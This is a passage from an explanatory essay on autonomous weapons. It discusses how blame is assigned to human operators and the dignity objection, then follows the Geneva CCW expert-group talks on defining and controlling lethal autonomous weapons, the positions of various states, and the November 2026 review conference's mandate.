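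Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its designers, despite having had little real control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation.

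The veto version of the mission lends itself to this result. The operator has ten seconds, a stop button, and perhaps a narrow picture of one truck. If the van burns, there will be a record that a person could have prevented it and did not. The commander who chose the square and whoever decided that ten seconds were enough will seem less responsible for the deaths than they are. In 2003 an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer who had not aborted the missile in flight, though he had never meant to fire it.

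Operators may feel less responsible than they are. Cummings calls this a "moral buffer", in which people come to see the computer as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility to it. Adding a person to the loop can therefore mean that superiors hold an operator responsible for a shot he does not feel responsible for.

A fairer rule would match blame to what each person could have known and changed. In the approval version, an operator who saw the van and fired bears much of the blame. If the operator had only a veto, much of the blame should shift to whoever set the time limit. If the operator had neither, it should fall on the commander who left civilians free to drive into a square he could no longer see. Courts won't always be able to convict any of them, but armies can dismiss people, compensate families and withdraw weapons without proving a crime.

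### The dignity objection

The dignity objection, unlike the arguments so far, would be the same even if the drone made fewer mistakes than people do. Heyns told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects, to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He thought a machine could not do justice to the gravity of the decision even if it was more accurate than a person.

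Boulanin and colleagues divide the objection into two parts: the weapon treats a human being as a pattern of data, and nobody can show mercy when the law would permit a killing. Both concerns matter most for weapons that target people. The drone targets trucks, but the trucks have drivers, so the concerns remain. They do not apply to an incoming missile, which carries nobody, and this is one reason even strict critics may accept automatic missile defence.

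Heller thinks that weapons decide nothing, and that a person decided to kill when choosing what the machine would attack. On mercy, he retells a Second World War story in which British soldiers at Anzio saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he had forgotten to stay under cover. They scared him off instead of shooting him, which displeased their sergeant because the man would now tell his fellow soldiers where the trenches were. The law did not require them to spare him, and Heller doubts that this kind of mercy is common enough to matter, especially among bomber crews, who cannot see anyone's face from 25,000 feet.

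He is probably right that it is rare, but it isn't confined to trenches. The Kiowa crews at Uruzgan were obeying the law rather than sparing lawful targets, yet they too could stop firing only because they were watching. Although the commander decided to kill, his decision was about trucks rather than these particular drivers.

Whether this wrongs the drivers is a moral question that testing the drone can't settle. Anyone who thinks it does should also worry about weapons with a person in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues note that the same concern could arise when people rely too heavily on a data point, such as a phone signal, in deciding whom to attack. An officer who took 20 seconds to approve killing a man because his phone records resembled a militant's also treated him as a pattern of data.

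## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been trying for more than a decade to agree on a common rule for human control of autonomous weapons. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

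In 2023 the parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to write "a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text. It adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

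### Which weapons the text covers

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if a person set the parameters of its targets. This contradicts Roff's view that whoever programs the parameters has already selected the target.

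The 2026 wording left out weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This would leave a loophole if all the launchers in a valley counted as a group. On the last day, In den Bosch closed most of that gap in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. He said that a specific group is one that those people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the definition covers that weapon. He added that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. His statement records how the group at the talks understood the paragraph and is not part of the text, but Colombia and Ireland want future work to build on the statement.

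On his reading, some of the weapons discussed so far would probably fall as follows:

| Weapon | Who or what picks the individual target | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Software | Yes |
| Harpy | Software, from a list of radar signatures | Yes |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia (as reconstructed) | Operators chose the petrol station, software probably a tank in it | Arguable |
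| Lavender, Maven | Software proposes, people approve | No, because neither fires anything |

Whether the definition covers the Molniya depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the operators had chosen it before launch and could say that the definition doesn't apply. If the target was the propane tank, the software picked it from a class of objects.

Israel wanted a wide exclusion. In the final session, according to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that once people have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", and therefore asked the group to delete a reference to the "moment of engagement". The argument reasonably describes a missile aimed at a depot that a commander approved yesterday, but it applies however old the judgement is. The planners at Minab had also determined a specific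 target, using a description that was years out of date.

### What the text says about human control

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- Command. The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses the legal obligations, especially those concerning how it identifies, selects and attacks targets.
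- Targets, time and area. Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself. They also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.
- Changes. The weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without a person, for example by learning during the mission.
- Switching off. People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

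The draft does not require a person in the loop, since nobody has to approve individual targets, or on the loop, since the words "and/or" make a supervisor optional. A drone without a radio link complies if it shuts itself down after an hour. The draft also sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks.

In den Bosch asked delegates in 2025 whether people could exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects anything, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group eventually answered yes. A week after the experts finished, delegates discussed the group's report at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (The UN's transcripts come from speech recognition, and some delegates spoke through interpreters, so quotations may contain occasional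 wrong words.) Italy's delegate said that people exercise control and judgement under the report "directly or indirectly". Türkiye had already said on the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control".

Earlier drafts were stricter. The November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the list of things states should do had replaced the ban. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft did not make clear that a lack of control "warrants a prohibition".

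The report lost more text in the final week, which Austria blamed on "a few delegations" it did not name. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the report no longer asked for weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. Ireland also regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on new legal reviews after someone modifies a weapon. The report also dropped the December draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Norway said that the report kept "a number of basic measures" on control but left out other important ones. Maat for Peace, an observer group, was still asking for precise limits on time, area and type of target, so any such limits in the report are probably general.

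The dropped ban would have mattered to the commander who sends a drone over a 10-kilometre square for an hour. He has restricted it to attacking army trucks within that area and time, and its four missiles limit it to four attacks. This satisfies every limit in the December draft, but he still can't anticipate who will be on the road at minute 40, which is the problem the ban addressed. Brazil maintains that the ban follows from existing law anyway. If so, the commander is still bound by it, although the report no longer states it.

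### Who wants binding rules

In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Its main reason is that users who cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do will find it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The ICRC hoped for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027.

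Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would settle some cases quickly. A tank or a warship qualifies, but a petrol station never does, even if soldiers fill up there. But an autonomous weapon could not attack a farmhouse that the enemy has turned into a command post, although the law of war may allow such an attack. Armies could still attack the farmhouse with a weapon that a person aims.

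Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol to the convention. Austria's delegate said at the September meeting that "humans must always remain in control" and warned that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches". Brazil criticised the report's gaps but called it a firm foundation for negotiations, and said the matter was too urgent to postpone indefinitely. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). A year later it spoke for 47 states.

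The United States and Russia oppose new binding instruments and argue that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March. The American delegate was more conciliatory in September, praising the "tremendous progress" on the human element. The delegate said the group "simply needs more time" on some issues, including how existing law applies to the weapons and when states should review modified ones. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. All of this would be compatible with the Pentagon's directive.

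Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive bans or restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages under the law of war because they could reduce harm. This resembles Arkin's argument, though Russia offered no evidence at the meeting. Russia called human control important but said that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Taken literally, this would allow a government to count programming a route as control.

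Israel emphasised that the report did not prejudge the legal force of any later instrument, and it wanted to continue the discussion within the convention. China supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. In its statement of a few sentences, China did not say whether the rules should be binding. China's defence ministry had said more about the weapons themselves in January, when it called swarms of autonomous drones the "new face of warfare", according to Rabechault and Zamora in *'A moral red line'?*.

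France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, on the principle that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, deputy director of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told Rabechault and Zamora that a commander ensures this through "appropriate control". The form of that control depends on the situation and on how critical the system is. France therefore seems to define the loop more broadly than the term "human-in-the-loop" does, and it might count a commander who set the limits in advance as being inside it. In Geneva, France said it could accept negotiations on an instrument but would work towards a mandate that everyone agreed on.

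Much of the disagreement is about how useful a treaty would be without the countries that build the weapons. Singapore told the September meeting that such a treaty would "hardly be considered effective". New Zealand had argued earlier in the meeting that common obligations would strengthen compliance with the law and were urgently needed. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines gives some support to both views. Governments negotiated it outside the convention, and it set a standard that most of the world accepted, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

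### The August appeal and the General Assembly vote

Before the experts' last session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people autonomously. Both have urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty, and Guterres wanted it finished by the end of 2026.

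In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to A News, the ICRC said 163 states supported the call. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but a resolution does not oblige any country to give up a weapon.

Other counts of support are lower because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 66 would be enough to win a majority vote but are far short of consensus. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of the 163 may want a weaker kind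 of instrument.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the convention's seventh review conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November. Most of them supported a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as quoted by Yeni Şafak. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the group's new mandate. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties had settled on "develop" instead.

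The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The change of verb has a limited effect because both activities require consensus. A government that opposes a treaty could have taken part in two years of negotiations and then refused the result. But supporters of a treaty lost a commitment to that goal. Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate" would not solve the outstanding issues, and the group could now spend much of its time on whether the rules should be binding. A binding protocol also looks unlikely before 2029, since the recommendation on legal form is not due until 2028 and governments would then have to adopt and ratify the text.

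Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though it fell short of what Guterres had asked for, and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Thöni used the same phrase about the outcome. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down" and said the delay put civilians at risk. It also complained that the parties had excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions. Human Rights Watch said the agreement lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances.

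Disputes over procedure also kept the parties from the conference's usual task of formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols. This disappointed Nakamitsu at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

### Software that proposes targets

Some analysts think the talks address the wrong part of the problem, or at least too little of it. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Rabechault and Zamora that the agenda was "very narrow" and left out the use of AI to generate targets, as in the American campaign against Iran. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations pointed out that such systems are already in wide use. She asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement "rather than simply providing a rubber stamp".

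The limit follows from the group's mandate, which covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, and from the definition, under which a system has to engage the target itself. Israel's argument also supports the limit in principle, because it holds that a person who determined the specific target has already made the judgement that matters. A narrow agenda is also more practical. The experts needed three years to agree on a description of weapons that fire by themselves, and a definition that also covered the ordinary databases, maps and image-analysis tools that help staff find targets would be much harder to negotiate.

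The argument from principle holds only if the person exercises judgment, and the Israeli officer who checked only for a male voice did not. The practical argument is better, but it would justify dealing with such software later or elsewhere, not leaving it unregulated.

The December draft asks states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which could be useful here. But the clause applies only to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, without anyone having to approve each recommendation. That definition excludes the systems used by officers who do approve recommendations, and they are the officers most exposed to automation bias.

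Extending the clause to them would need consensus too. At the September meeting, Russia objected to adding topics such as explosive weapons in towns and said that the parties should take up only new issues that already had everyone's agreement.
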